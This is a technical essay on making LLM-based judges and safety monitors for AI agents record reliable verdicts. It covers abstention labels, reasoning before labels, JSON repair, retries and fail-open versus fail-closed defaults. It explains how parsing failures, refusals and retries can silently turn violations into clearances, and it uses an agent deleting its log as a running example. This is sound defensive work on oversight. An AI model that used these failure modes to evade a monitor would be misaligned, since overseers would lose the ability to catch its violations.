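where c is the cost of an abstention compared with a wrong decision, from 0 to 1. In one of its experiments, a Qwen judge that always took the most probable token made 12.8 points fewer wrong decisions than one that sampled at random, but abstained 14.7 points more often. The two settings break even when c is 12.8/14.7, or about 0.87. If a person's review costs a tenth as much as a wrong verdict, the more cautious setting is clearly better. The estimate is uncertain, however, and the data firmly support that conclusion only for c below 0.165. The formula also treats all wrong verdicts as equally bad, whereas a monitor's missed violation is usually worse than a false alarm.

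A single "unclear" label also mixes two problems that need different responses. If evidence is missing, as when the agent has deleted its log, someone has to look for it. If the evidence is complete but the rule is ambiguous, someone has to clarify the rule. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares the usual forced choice with a task in which the judge selects every option it finds reasonable. A judge that selects both "Yes" and "No" has shown that the rule supports either reading, which a forced choice would hide. A monitor's schema could separate the two problems by letting the judge mark both verdicts as reasonable and adding a label for missing evidence.

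Allowing abstention doesn't help if the model picks a definite label when it should abstain. The small Qwen3 models had "None" in both the prompt and the list of allowed labels, but they still lost a third of their correct abstentions when the software enforced the list.

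## Whether the judge can reason before it gives a label

An "unclear" label helps only if the judge has worked out that the case is unclear by the time it reaches the label. Since a model can't revise earlier tokens, a label can't depend on a reason that comes after it. Here are the field definitions from two schemas for the log-deletion monitor, which differ only in their order:

```
Reason first:
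{"reason": {"type": "string"}, "suspicious": {"type": "boolean"}}

Verdict first:
{"suspicious": {"type": "boolean"}, "reason": {"type": "string"}}
```

Write x for the case, r for the reason and v for the verdict. With the reason first, the probability of a verdict is an average over all the reasons the model might write:

P(v) = Σ P(r | x) × P(v | x, r), summed over r.

If the verdict comes first, the model picks v using only x and then writes an explanation. The explanation may show that the command would have emptied the whole folder anyway, but the model has already output `true`.

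Schema validation doesn't show whether the judge wrote its reasoning before its label. The fields of a JSON object are unordered, so a reply with the two swapped still fits the schema, and only the raw reply shows which came first.

Field order matters less when a model has hidden thinking. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they begin the reply, so even a label at the start of the reply can depend on reasoning. This works only if the mask is not applied to the hidden reasoning, as was the case when Lee and colleagues enforced formats on thinking models. In their tests, the amount of thinking varied with the difficulty of the question, not with the format. A developer can check a particular service by comparing the number of thinking tokens with enforcement on and off.

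### What a bare label cannot compute

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that a grammar permitting only final answers limits the problems a model can solve. A model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Earlier research had shown that a circuit of constant depth can do everything that happens in one such pass. The circuit may get wider for longer inputs, but the number of sequential steps stays the same. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰. A grammar that allows only "yes" and "no" gives the model a single pass. With any finite list of answers, the number of passes is still capped by the length of the longest answer.

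Some problems seem to need more successive steps as they grow. *CRANE* gives the example of deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another. No model of this kind can solve that problem for networks of every size unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NL are equal, which most experts doubt. A monitor can face the same problem when it has to decide whether the contents of a secret file could have ended up in a public upload, because it may have to follow a long chain of copies and renames.

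The limit disappears if the grammar lets the judge write out intermediate steps before its label. For any step-by-step procedure of reasonable length, there is a model that can carry it out, using one token per step, and then answer in the required form.

The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and deterministic output. It covers only grammars with a finite list of answers. A verdict-first schema with a free-text reason allows infinitely many replies, so it strictly falls outside the proof, but its label still comes after a fixed number of passes, so the same argument should apply to that label. The result also concerns inputs of unlimited length. It doesn't show how many file copies would defeat a particular monitor, and a large model might handle any chain of copies that occurs in practice. The existence of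 a suitable model also doesn't mean that a trained judge would use the extra room well.

The mask is not the source of this limit, because a model that obeys an instruction to answer in one word gets just as few passes. Banerjee and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Nine open models solved word problems with variables in place of numbers, and their average accuracy was:

| | Nothing enforced | Form of the expression enforced |
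|---|---|---|
| No request for reasoning | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 31.6% | 36.7% |

Reasoning raised accuracy with or without format enforcement. Enforcement did not lower average accuracy, whether or not the model reasoned first. Some of the gain from enforcement came from the software also ruling out variables that did not occur in the problem.

This limit can affect the first stage of Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, which answers in one word. The second stage uses reasoning but receives only flagged actions, so it can clear an action but can't catch one that the first stage missed.

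### Evidence from judges

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called SAGE that needs no correct answers. Thirteen judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. A comparison counted as inconsistent if swapping the two answers changed the outcome. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

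The judges normally explained themselves and then gave a verdict. In a second experiment, the prompt told them to give the verdict directly. These are the shares of inconsistent comparisons for eight of the judges:

| Judge | Easy set, explained → direct | Hard set, explained → direct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% → 15.2% | 43.6% → 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
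| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% → 12.9% | 38.8% → 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% → 19.1% | 41.5% → 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |

Without the explanation, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent on the easy set, but only seven did on the hard set. Feng and colleagues ran two Qwen3 judges ten times each, and the standard deviation between runs was below 0.3 points. So changes of less than a point could be due to chance, but changes of five points or more almost certainly are not, at least for these questions.

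Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation, while the best ones cope without it or even improve. The biggest losses in consistency fit that conclusion, but the biggest gains came from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, which were among the three least consistent judges on the hard set when they explained themselves. A judge's general strength is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation will make it more consistent.

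A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, as it would be if it always preferred the longer answer. Across the thirteen judges, the less consistent ones did tend to make more errors on a test with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89). But this correlation compares different judges, so it doesn't establish that one judge becomes more accurate when a new prompt makes it more consistent.

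*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of reply: a critique followed by a verdict, a verdict followed by a critique, and a verdict alone. The judges decided whether answers to medical and science questions met criteria such as "tells the user to go to the hospital". Zhang and colleagues used these verdicts as rewards to train two small models, and a stronger model graded what the trained models wrote. Two judges, two trained models and four test sets gave 16 comparisons.

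Putting the verdict first gave the best average score in 12 of the 16, counting ties. Most of the margins are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. As a rough yardstick, the gap between verdict-first and critique-first is larger than their two standard deviations added together in only six comparisons:

- Five of the six favour the verdict first, all with the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B. The largest is a rise from 0.302 to 0.346 on science questions.
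- The other favours the critique first, by 0.383 to 0.366, with the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger, 7-billion-parameter model and report that the verdict-first form did better on three of four test sets. However, its gains on those three add up to 0.014, which is less than the 0.035 it lost on the fourth.

They suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique, which then leads it to a wrong verdict. This is plausible, but asking for the verdict alone should then have helped as well, and it made no clear difference. Compared with critique-first, it raised the average score in eight comparisons and lowered it in seven. The text of the critique can't explain a difference between the two forms that start with the verdict, because in both the judge writes the label before any critique. Either the request for a justification changes the label, or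 the difference is chance.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the verdicts directly against the majority vote of three stronger models. The verdict-first form was the most accurate in five of eight settings, which is weak evidence for it. Compared with critique-first, it made judges better at recognizing when an answer met a criterion and worse at recognizing when an answer failed one. With the same shift, a monitor where true means a violation would catch more violations and raise more false alarms.

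In seven of eight settings, the critique supported the verdict more often when it came after the verdict, as one would expect of text written to justify a label. This doesn't necessarily help an auditor, because a critique that contradicts its verdict is easier to notice than one that smoothly defends a wrong verdict.

The two studies' results may differ because their judging tasks required different amounts of reasoning. Comparing two long answers means weighing many points, while checking one criterion may take a single step. Neither study tested monitoring, but if this explanation is right, reasoning before giving a label should matter more for a monitor that traces actions through a long log than for one that checks whether a command touches a forbidden folder.

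### Field names as instructions

A field's name comes before its value, so the model reads the name while writing the value. When the schema is enforced, the software inserts that name even if the model would not have generated it. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026), seven open models answered math problems in an enforced schema with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. Le renamed the reasoning field from "steps" to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps" in the enforced schema, in the prompt's description of the schema, or in both.

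On GSM8K, changing only the enforced name had a statistically significant effect on the accuracy of all seven models, raising it for five and lowering it for two. Qwen2.5-7B gained 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 9.8), and Llama-3.2-3B lost 12.1 (9.0 to 15.1). On the harder Math500, only two of the seven effects were significant, and both were losses.

The losses may come less from the new name than from the mismatch between schema and prompt, since the prompt still described a field called "steps". On each of the two tests, six of the seven models did better when the prompt and the enforced schema both used the long name than when both used "steps". On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.5% with "steps" in both places, 68.5% with the long name in both, and 48.5% with the long name only in the schema. Renaming a monitor's labels in the schema but not in the prompt is a similar mistake.

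The effects also depend on how the software picks tokens. Enforcing the name raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's GSM8K score by 6.4 points when the software always took the most probable token, but lowered it by 13.4 points when the software sampled at random.

Le tested only mathematics, so nobody knows how large the effect is for verdicts. But a `violation_reason` field placed before the verdict would prompt the monitor to give reasons for a violation before deciding whether there was one. A neutral name such as `evidence` avoids that. A developer who renames a field should test the monitor again, as after any other change to the prompt.

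### Four ways to reason first

A reason-first schema still makes the judge reason inside JSON. Four other methods let it reason in ordinary text and enforce the format only afterwards:

- With a second formatting call, the judge answers in free text, without any mention of a format. The software then passes that answer to a model, which may be the same one, and asks for it in the schema.
- With thinking, a single call does both jobs. The model reasons in hidden text that the mask doesn't touch, and the mask applies once the visible reply begins.
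- With a trigger, the model writes freely until it produces a particular token, which makes the software turn on the mask. The model then completes the formatted answer in the same reply.
- With a draft, the model first writes a free answer. The software puts this into the context, and the model writes the enforced answer with the draft in view. This is the method behind Reddy and colleagues' large gain on GSM8K.

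Lee and colleagues measured how well the first two methods recover accuracy lost to formatting. They compared each method with a formatted reply written in one go, across the same 72 combinations of open model, task and format. The second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Thinking improved accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. Thinking was very reliable in mathematics, where accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations and fell in none, but not on logic puzzles, where it rose in 13 and fell in 8.

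Some of the 9.2 points probably have nothing to do with the format, because thinking can improve free-text answers too. It is fairer to compare formatted and free-text answers from the same model, both with thinking. In that comparison, formatted answers ranged from 3 points worse to 8 points better, depending on the model and task. Without thinking, they ranged from 11 points worse to 3 points better, so thinking removed most of the loss. The newer closed models in the study had little loss to recover, so the second call might not be worth the extra time and roughly doubled token use for a monitor built on one of them.

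The trigger method avoids the second call, but the choice of trigger matters. In *CRANE*, a pair of opening angle brackets turns the mask on and a closing pair turns it off. If the model never writes the opening pair, the mask stays off and there may be no readable verdict. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried an opening brace and the marker that ends the model's reply as triggers. A brace can appear in the middle of the reasoning and cut it short, which would be a particular problem for a monitor that quotes commands or JSON logs. The end marker is safer because the model writes it only when it has finished. The software then discards the marker and makes the model continue with the formatted answer.

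For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, accuracy in percent was:

| Method | GSM8K | Last letters | Shuffled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, read by a strict pattern | 66.2 | 41.9 | 1.0 |
| JSON enforced from the start, reasoning field first | 48.9 | 28.0 | 15.7 |
| Free text, then a larger model extracts the answer | 74.7 | 70.1 | 27.0 |
| Free text, then enforcement at the end marker | 77.9 | 70.3 | 39.2 |

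The first row mostly measures whether answers fit the pattern. On shuffled objects, the model tended to name the right dance partner when the scoring required the letter of an option, so nearly every free answer counted as wrong. The trigger method fixed this by making the same model add the letter. The second row is more worrying for anyone who relies on a reason-first schema, but the test put that schema at a disadvantage because the prompts asked for a plain-text answer and didn't mention JSON. Gemma 2 scored 84.2% on GSM8K in the same enforced format, close to its 86.9% with the trigger.

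A label may not follow from the reasoning written before it. In the example Nguyen and colleagues use to illustrate their method, the model gets the second swap of partners wrong but still names the right partner at the end.

### When the second call misreports the first

The second call adds the risk of recording a different answer from the one the first call gave. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. Their first call was identical to the free-text condition, so a second call that only copied the answer should have matched free-text accuracy. In the runs without thinking, accuracy instead ranged from 7 points below the free-text level to 8 points above it.

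Copying can't improve an answer, but the second prompt included the original question, so the model could solve it again. Some of the gain may also have come from formatted answers being easier to score. Nemotron lost the 7 points on the science questions, where the second call recovered almost nothing. With thinking turned on, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 lost 9 points in mathematics after the second call, compared with 2 when it wrote the formatted answer directly. These figures are net changes, so a second call that corrects 10% of the answers and spoils 3% shows a gain of 7 points.

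A second attempt at the question is welcome on a benchmark if it raises the score, but in a monitor it means that the recorded verdict may come from a different judgment than the reasoning on file. A developer can prevent this by leaving the case out of the second prompt, but the second model then has to interpret the first one's text. This was unreliable when models read other models' security analyses that contained no explicit verdict.

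The second call is also subject to the schema. If the judge concludes in the first call that there isn't enough evidence about the deleted log, but must answer true or false in the second, the record will contain an invented verdict even though the judge reasoned freely. It helps if the schema includes an "unclear" label and the first call ends with a line that gives the verdict as one of the schema's labels. The second call then only has to copy that label, and ordinary software can check that it did.

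## Whether repair and retries preserve the verdict

When a judge's reply doesn't parse, the pipeline can edit the reply or ask for a new one. Many developers treat both as routine cleanup. The documentation of json_repair, a Python library that repairs broken JSON, describes language models' mistakes as "simple enough to be fixed without destroying the content".

Brady (2026) argues against such repairs in *Springdrift*, which describes a system that runs an agent for weeks at a time. Brady's objection is that they pile up as special cases and silently accept changes in the output format. Springdrift instead checks structured replies against a schema and, if one fails, asks the model again with the error message. It does this even for the forecasts behind its safety checks. Brady doesn't compare the two approaches experimentally, and retrying has its own problem, because a model that answers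 again makes a new judgment.

Each view is correct for some operations. A repair is safe if the raw reply already contains exactly one complete verdict and the repair does not change it.

### Eight operations, in order of risk

The table shows what eight common operations do to invented replies from the log-deletion monitor, whose schema has a true-or-false field called `suspicious`. The verdicts in the last three rows are only examples, because they depend on what a model writes next.

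| Operation | Raw reply | Verdict recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a code fence | `{"suspicious": true, "reason": "Log deleted"}` between two lines of backticks | true |
| Close a truncated object | `{"suspicious": true, "reason": "The comma` | true |
| Take the first or last label found | `Verdict: false. Proof of intent would make it true.` | false (first) or true (last) |
| Map a misspelt field name | `{"unsuspicious": true}` | true |
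| Convert the type | `{"suspicious": "unclear"}` | true |
| Have a second model rewrite the reply | `The timing is odd, but this may be routine.` | false |
| Ask again with the error message | `{"suspicious": "unclear"}` | false |
| Switch to another model | `I can't assist with this request.` | false |

A code fence is a pair of markers that sets off code in Markdown. Removing it doesn't change the JSON inside, but the JSON may still be invalid. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) checked replies with Pydantic, a Python library that compares data with a schema. Of 681 fenced replies that had failed, 48.0% passed once Verma removed the fence. Most of the others contained a text field that was too long. If a reply contains two fenced objects, such as a draft and a correction, the software also has to choose between them.

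Closing a truncated JSON object is safe if the verdict came first and is complete. If the reason comes first, as it should when the judge needs room to reason, a reply that reaches the length limit may contain no verdict. By default, json_repair fills missing values with null or empty text. Its optional "salvage" mode can fill a missing required field with the first value on the schema's list of permitted labels. If that list starts with `no_issue`, a reply that breaks off before its verdict could become `no_issue`, and putting `violation` first could turn the same reply into `violation`.

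Truncation can also change a number without making it look wrong. If a judge writes its suspicion score digit by digit and the reply stops after the first digit of 85, a repair that closes the object records 8. Instructor is a library for getting structured data from models. Its *Error Handling* lists a separate error for replies cut off at the token limit, which lets a developer handle truncation differently from a missing bracket.

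Choosing the first or last label requires a guess about how the judge writes. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of chatbot answers and finish with a label in double brackets. Yorke's parser takes the last label because a judge may discuss several before choosing one. This makes sense for a finished reply, but if the reply breaks off during the discussion, the last label may be one the judge would have rejected.

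Mapping misspelt field names to the expected ones is risky because a small change in spelling can reverse the meaning. Python's standard text-matching tool rates "suspicion" as 84% similar to `suspicious`, but "unsuspicious" as 91% similar. Any threshold low enough to accept "suspicion" will therefore also accept "unsuspicious", which means the opposite.

Leaving misspelt field names uncorrected can also change the verdict. In the default mode that Verma used, Pydantic ignores fields that aren't in the schema. If the schema gives `suspicious` a default value of false, the reply `{"suspicous": true}` passes validation and the pipeline records false.

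Type conversion is harmless when the original value has only one meaning, such as "yes" in a true-or-false field. Pydantic rejects "unclear" in such a field, whereas Python's built-in conversion turns it into true. When given a schema, json_repair converts "yes", "no", 1 and 0 to truth values. If a judge wrote 1 to mean one out of ten, json_repair would record its mildest score as true.

With a schema, json_repair also drops fields that the schema disallows, even from replies that were already valid JSON. If a judge adds a disallowed field such as `"confidence": "very low"` to its verdict, json_repair keeps the verdict but removes the statement of doubt. Salvage mode also drops list items it can't repair. In one example in the documentation, it drops the second of two scored items because the score is "N/A". If these were a judge's scores, the record would no longer show that the judge had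 declined to score that item.

### Passing the reply to another model

LangChain's *How to retry when a parsing error occurs* shows what happens when a second model repairs a reply that lacks information. LangChain is a library for building software on language models. In the guide's example, a user asks who an actor's girlfriend is, and the model replies `{"action": "search"}` without a search term. One repair tool supplies "input" as the search term. Another supplies a sensible one, "leo di caprio girlfriend".

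LangChain's source code shows that the first tool sends the second model only the format instructions, the failed reply and the error message. The second tool sends it the original prompt and the failed reply, but not the error message.

A monitor's developer also has to choose whether to show the case to the second model, which repairs the first judge's output. Without the case, the second model can't judge it afresh, but it has to guess any verdict the first judge left out. If it sees the case, it can judge it properly, but may reach a different verdict from the first judge. The first tool returns an ordinary parsed object made from the rewritten text, and nothing in that object shows the receiving program that a second model was involved.

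Asking the original judge again raises similar problems, and the wording of the request matters. An older version of LangChain's retry prompt stated that the model's reply "did not satisfy the constraints given in the Prompt". A judge's prompt contains criteria for the verdict as well as formatting rules, so this message leaves unclear which kind of constraint the reply broke. Another version adds the details of the error.

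Instructor also sends validation errors back to the model, according to LiteLLM's *Instructor*, a guide to using the two libraries together. Specific error messages help the model correct the right part of its output. But a message requiring true or false is also an instruction to the judge not to abstain.

Guardrails AI, a library for checking model outputs, makes developers choose explicitly what happens when a check fails. Its *Error and Remediation* page lists seven actions, including editing the value, dropping it, asking again and raising an error. Another documentation page shows how some of these settings handle the reply "damn you!" Editing turns it into "you!", dropping it leaves an empty response, and doing nothing returns it unchanged but logs the failure.

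When the Guardrails AI library edits an output, the validation status it reports describes the edited text. In one example, the library replaces a person's name and email address with placeholders and then reports that validation passed. The same edit could remove evidence from a monitor's explanation. The library does keep the original failure in its history, and its documentation recommends that complex applications raise errors instead of editing the output or asking the model again.

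### How retries select a verdict

Retries can bias the recorded verdicts even if each new reply comes from the same judge with the same prompt. In an invented example, a judge assessing one action concludes "violation" in 60% of draws and "no violation" in the other 40%. Its "violation" replies fail to parse half the time, while its "no violation" replies fail 2% of the time.

Out of 1,000 first replies:

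| Conclusion | Replies | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| No violation | 400 | 392 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 692 | 308 |

Only 300 of the 692 readable verdicts, or 43%, are violations. If the software retries the other 308 cases, the new replies have the same proportions, so 43% of the newly readable verdicts are violations too. However many times the software retries, 43% of the recorded verdicts are violations, although the judge finds a violation 60% of the time.

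In general, let p be the probability that the judge concludes "violation", and let f₁ and f₀ be the failure rates of replies that do and don't reach that conclusion. The recorded share of violations is

p(1 − f₁) / [p(1 − f₁) + (1 − p)(1 − f₀)].

Retrying multiplies the odds of "violation" by (1 − f₁)/(1 − f₀). Here this is 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51, so the odds fall by almost half.

The usual measure of a retry system, the share of cases without a readable verdict, would not reveal this. That share falls from 30.8% after the first attempt to 0.9% after three retries, while the recorded share of violations stays at 43%. The unreadable replies were strong evidence of violations, since 300 of the 308 had concluded "violation". After enough retries, about 170 of those 300 cases are recorded as "no violation".

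A majority vote over many such verdicts would make the problem worse. "Violation" would usually win with 60% of the vote if all the judge's conclusions were counted, but would usually lose with 43% if only the readable ones were.

The effect is small when the judge is nearly certain and larger when it might answer either way. If a judge concludes "violation" in 99% of draws, that verdict is still recorded 98% of the time, but at 90% of draws, it is recorded only 82% of the time. Retries can also remove the bias from dropping unreadable replies. In the earlier example, where every conclusion was right but software could read only 80% of the violation verdicts, enough retries would recover all 100 violations.

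The calculation assumes that each retry is an independent draw. If the software always takes the most probable token, an unchanged retry will usually produce the same broken reply, so developers tend to change the prompt or add randomness. An error message can reduce the selection effect by helping the judge fix its punctuation. The judge may also copy its previous verdict if the failed reply is still in the conversation, as it was in Verma's tests. But the message can change the judge's conclusion, so its overall effect needs measuring.

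Retries after network errors are less of a concern than retries after invalid replies, because a lost connection usually has nothing to do with the verdict. Guardrails AI lists "an incorrect structure" alongside connection errors and rate limits as reasons to retry automatically. Instructor counts the two kinds of retry separately. In its example, a rate-limit error, an invalid reply, a server error and a valid reply make four requests but only two attempts, because the rate-limit and server errors don't count as attempts.

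When every attempt fails, Instructor raises an error that includes the failed attempts, with their raw text where available. If a later attempt succeeds, Instructor doesn't raise this error, so a developer who wants to know whether the verdict changed has to save each reply as it arrives.

### Why failures may depend on the conclusion

A judge doesn't need to be hiding anything for its failures to depend on its conclusion. One ordinary cause is quoted evidence. A text value in JSON ends at the next quotation mark unless a backslash comes before it. A monitor that finds a violation might quote the command that proves it, as in this reply:

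```
{"suspicious": true, "reason": "The agent ran rm -r "logs/agent""}
```

The quotation mark before `logs` ends the text early, so the reply doesn't parse. A monitor that clears the same command might write only "Routine clean-up", which contains nothing to escape.

Length is another cause. If a judge explains violations in more detail, those replies will reach the token limit more often. In some monitors, replies that clear a command could reach it more often instead, because clearing a suspicious-looking command may take a longer explanation than flagging it. In an earlier round of Yorke's tests, 24 of 9,996 replies contained no readable verdict. Of these, 14 had reached the limit, four ended in a very long run of blank space, and six were of normal length but had no label. The published figures don't show whether the failures were related to the judge's conclusion.

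Refusals are the cause of failure most likely to be concentrated in serious cases. A judge may decline to assess material because it is harmful, and a normal refusal contains no verdict in the required format. Yorke's coding and mathematics prompts gave the judge little reason to refuse, and refusals were not among the causes of failure. Refusals did lead to missing verdicts in the earlier studies of harmful material, *SomaliBench Eval* and Saffari and Pierri's audit.

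Treating a refusal as a formatting error can turn it into a clearance. If the judge refuses and the software replies that the output must be JSON, the judge may answer with `{"suspicious": false, "reason": "I can't assess this content."}`. This is valid JSON, so the software can record the action as harmless even though the judge declined to assess it. A keyword search can cause the opposite error by matching "unsafe" in "I can't evaluate unsafe content" and recording the refusal as a finding that the content is unsafe.

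Repeating the request until the judge stops refusing creates another selection effect. The judge might answer mainly on attempts where it reads the material as mild, which would make the recorded verdicts too lenient. Sending refused cases to a second model avoids this, but that model then judges a disproportionate share of the most harmful cases. Its accuracy on a random sample of ordinary cases would be weak evidence of how well it judges them.

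### A repair loop that nearly always produces valid output

Verma's study is the most detailed test of a retry loop. It covered nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, a model filled in three forms in turn: the people and things mentioned, the relevant facts, and an answer with a confidence score. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, and FinanceBench, which covers company finances.

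The prompt contained the schema, but no software enforced it during generation. When a reply failed, the software sent it back with the error message and allowed up to three more attempts. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, for these main reasons:

| Problem | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text outside the length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong form | 126 | 11.2% |
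| Schema returned instead of a filled-in form | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other parsing error | 1 | 0.1% |

By the usual measure, the loop worked very well. It eventually produced valid output for 679 of the 704 forms that failed at first (96%). In each run, one model worked on one question, and 948 of the 973 runs completed all three forms.

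Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures. It put all 475 of its first attempts in a code fence, despite an instruction not to. Without Haiku, the failure rate falls from 28.2% to 9.3%. Models with similar failure rates also failed in different ways. GPT-4o mostly returned the schema itself, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly exceeded length limits.

Haiku's remaining failures show why a retry message needs to include the real problem. Haiku ran out of attempts on 24 forms, and the last attempt on each broke a length limit. The first attempt had already exceeded the same limit, but the code fence caused a parsing error before Pydantic could check the length, so the error message did not mention the limit. Across the whole study, 354 of 1,101 retry messages omitted a second problem in this way. Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the error message, but did not test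 whether this would help.

Verma checked only whether replies fitted the schema, not whether their contents were right or stayed the same between attempts. Every retry included the error message, so we can't tell from the results how much the message helped compared with simply trying again.

The error counts show that many repairs had to change the contents. Removing the fence would have been enough for 327 of the 1,126 failures. In about 750 others, the model could pass only by changing a value, usually by shortening text. One GPT-5.6 model wrote the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, which failed because identifiers had to begin with a letter. Adding "building" in front would have made it valid, but so would many other changes, and the task gave no rule for choosing among them.

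Asking a judge to shorten its explanation can change its verdict. If the schema puts the reason first, the judge writes the verdict after the shortened reason, which may leave out relevant evidence. Verma found that Sonnet 4.6 often exceeded the limits only slightly, with answers of 417 to 500 characters where the schema allowed 400. When Verma checked the same 178 replies against a schema with higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. For a monitor, raising an arbitrary limit is safer than asking the judge to rewrite its reasoning.

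### How much a new judgment can differ

No study has measured how often repairs or retries flip a safety verdict. Verma's published data would allow a related test, because it includes the raw text of every attempt. About 220 first attempts at the final answer failed, so a researcher could compare many of the original answers and confidence scores with the ones that eventually passed. These are answers to test questions rather than safety verdicts, but the comparison would show whether a successful repair usually preserves meaning.

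Yorke's results suggest how much a retry alone can change a verdict. GPT-4.1 judged 500 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders, and Yorke combined the two judgments into a win, loss or tie. Repeating this with the same prompt and model version, and no deliberate randomness, changed 21.2% of the outcomes. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of all outcomes reversed from one winner to the other.

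Switching models changed more:

| New judge | Outcomes changed | Winner reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 again | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.3% | 7.9% |

About half the changes with Gemini would probably have occurred anyway, because repeating GPT-4.1's judgments in the same part of the study changed about 19% of outcomes. Gemini's provider settings also differed from GPT-4.1's, so some of the changes may be due to the settings rather than the model. The switch moved the overall score by only 0.18 points out of 100, so a developer who checked a fallback judge only by its average score would have thought the two interchangeable.

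Yorke chose two chatbots of nearly equal quality, which produced many close cases. When the first judgment was a tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a repeat, compared with about 5% when the judge had strongly preferred one answer. For a monitor with an "unclear" label, changes into and out of a tie are probably the closest comparison. A monitor that must answer true or false has no such label, so the reversal rates may be more relevant. Neither set of figures directly estimates the effect of retries, because nearly all of Yorke's replies parsed the first time, and replies that fail to parse may come from harder cases.

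In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) limit what a model may change when it repairs a test question, a rule that a monitor's developer could adapt. One model writes the questions and a second checks them. If the checker finds a formatting error, the first model may change only the structure, but if it finds a substantive problem, the first model may change the question or its correct answer. Every repaired question goes through all the checks again.

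Under this rule, a monitoring pipeline would allow a structural repair only when the raw reply contains one complete verdict. It would log the result of any other repair as a new judgment and keep the original reply beside it. Islam and colleagues rely on a language model to follow the rule when it fixes the format. When the output is a verdict, ordinary software can check that the rule was followed by comparing the label before and after the repair.

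## What happens when no verdict is read or none reaches the decision

If repairs and retries produce no verdict, the software must record the case as safe, unsafe or unknown, drop it, or send it to a person. In a benchmark, this choice changes the reported percentage. A monitor has fewer workable options because an agent is waiting for an answer, and recording "unknown" doesn't determine whether the action may go ahead.

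In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 100 violations, software could read the verdict on 98% of the harmless actions but only 80% of the violations. That leaves 38 actions without a readable verdict, and 20 of them are violations.

| Choice for the 38 actions | Effect in a monitor | Violation rate in a benchmark (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Record safe | Lets through 20 violations | 8.0% |
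| Record unsafe | Stops 18 harmless actions | 11.8% |
| Drop | Not possible, since the action either runs or doesn't | 8.3% |
| Record unknown | Needs a further rule for what "unknown" triggers | Somewhere from 8.0% to 11.8% |
| Ask a person | Costs 38 reviews | 10.0%, if the reviews are right |

### Failing open and failing closed

The main argument for failing open, which means letting the action through, is that checks often fail for reasons unrelated to the action. If the judge's provider has an outage, a monitor that fails closed stops every agent until the outage ends. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can itself cause damage, and users who lose work this way may turn the monitor off.

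However, a missing verdict can itself be evidence of a problem. In the example, 53% of the actions without a verdict are violations, compared with 10% of all actions. Refusals could produce this pattern in practice, since judges tend to refuse the most harmful material.

Let u be the share of violations among actions without a verdict, M the harm from a missed violation and B the harm from stopping a harmless action. Failing open costs u × M per action on average, and failing closed costs (1 − u) × B, so failing closed is better when

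M / B > (1 − u) / u.

If failures are unrelated to the action, the probability u that an action without a verdict is a violation is 10%. Blocking the action (failing closed) is then better than allowing it (failing open) only if a missed violation is more than nine times as harmful as a false stop. If u is 53%, failing closed is better even if a missed violation is slightly less harmful than a false stop. Asking a person is better than either option if the reviewer is reliable and the burden of a review is smaller than the expected harm from each option.

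Since u depends on why the check failed, using a single default for all failures is crude. A refusal may reveal a lot about the action, unlike a lost connection. During an outage, every action goes unchecked, so a monitor could reasonably hold irreversible actions and let the others run.

### Defaults in published studies

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* counts an unreadable judgment as a safety failure by default. This is cautious, but it counts the judge's errors against the model under test. If 1% of judgments were unreadable, the rule could make a true failure rate of 1% look like 2%. The study never had to use this default, but the software applies it only after searching the unparsed reply for any permitted label, so some recorded labels could have come from replies that didn't parse.

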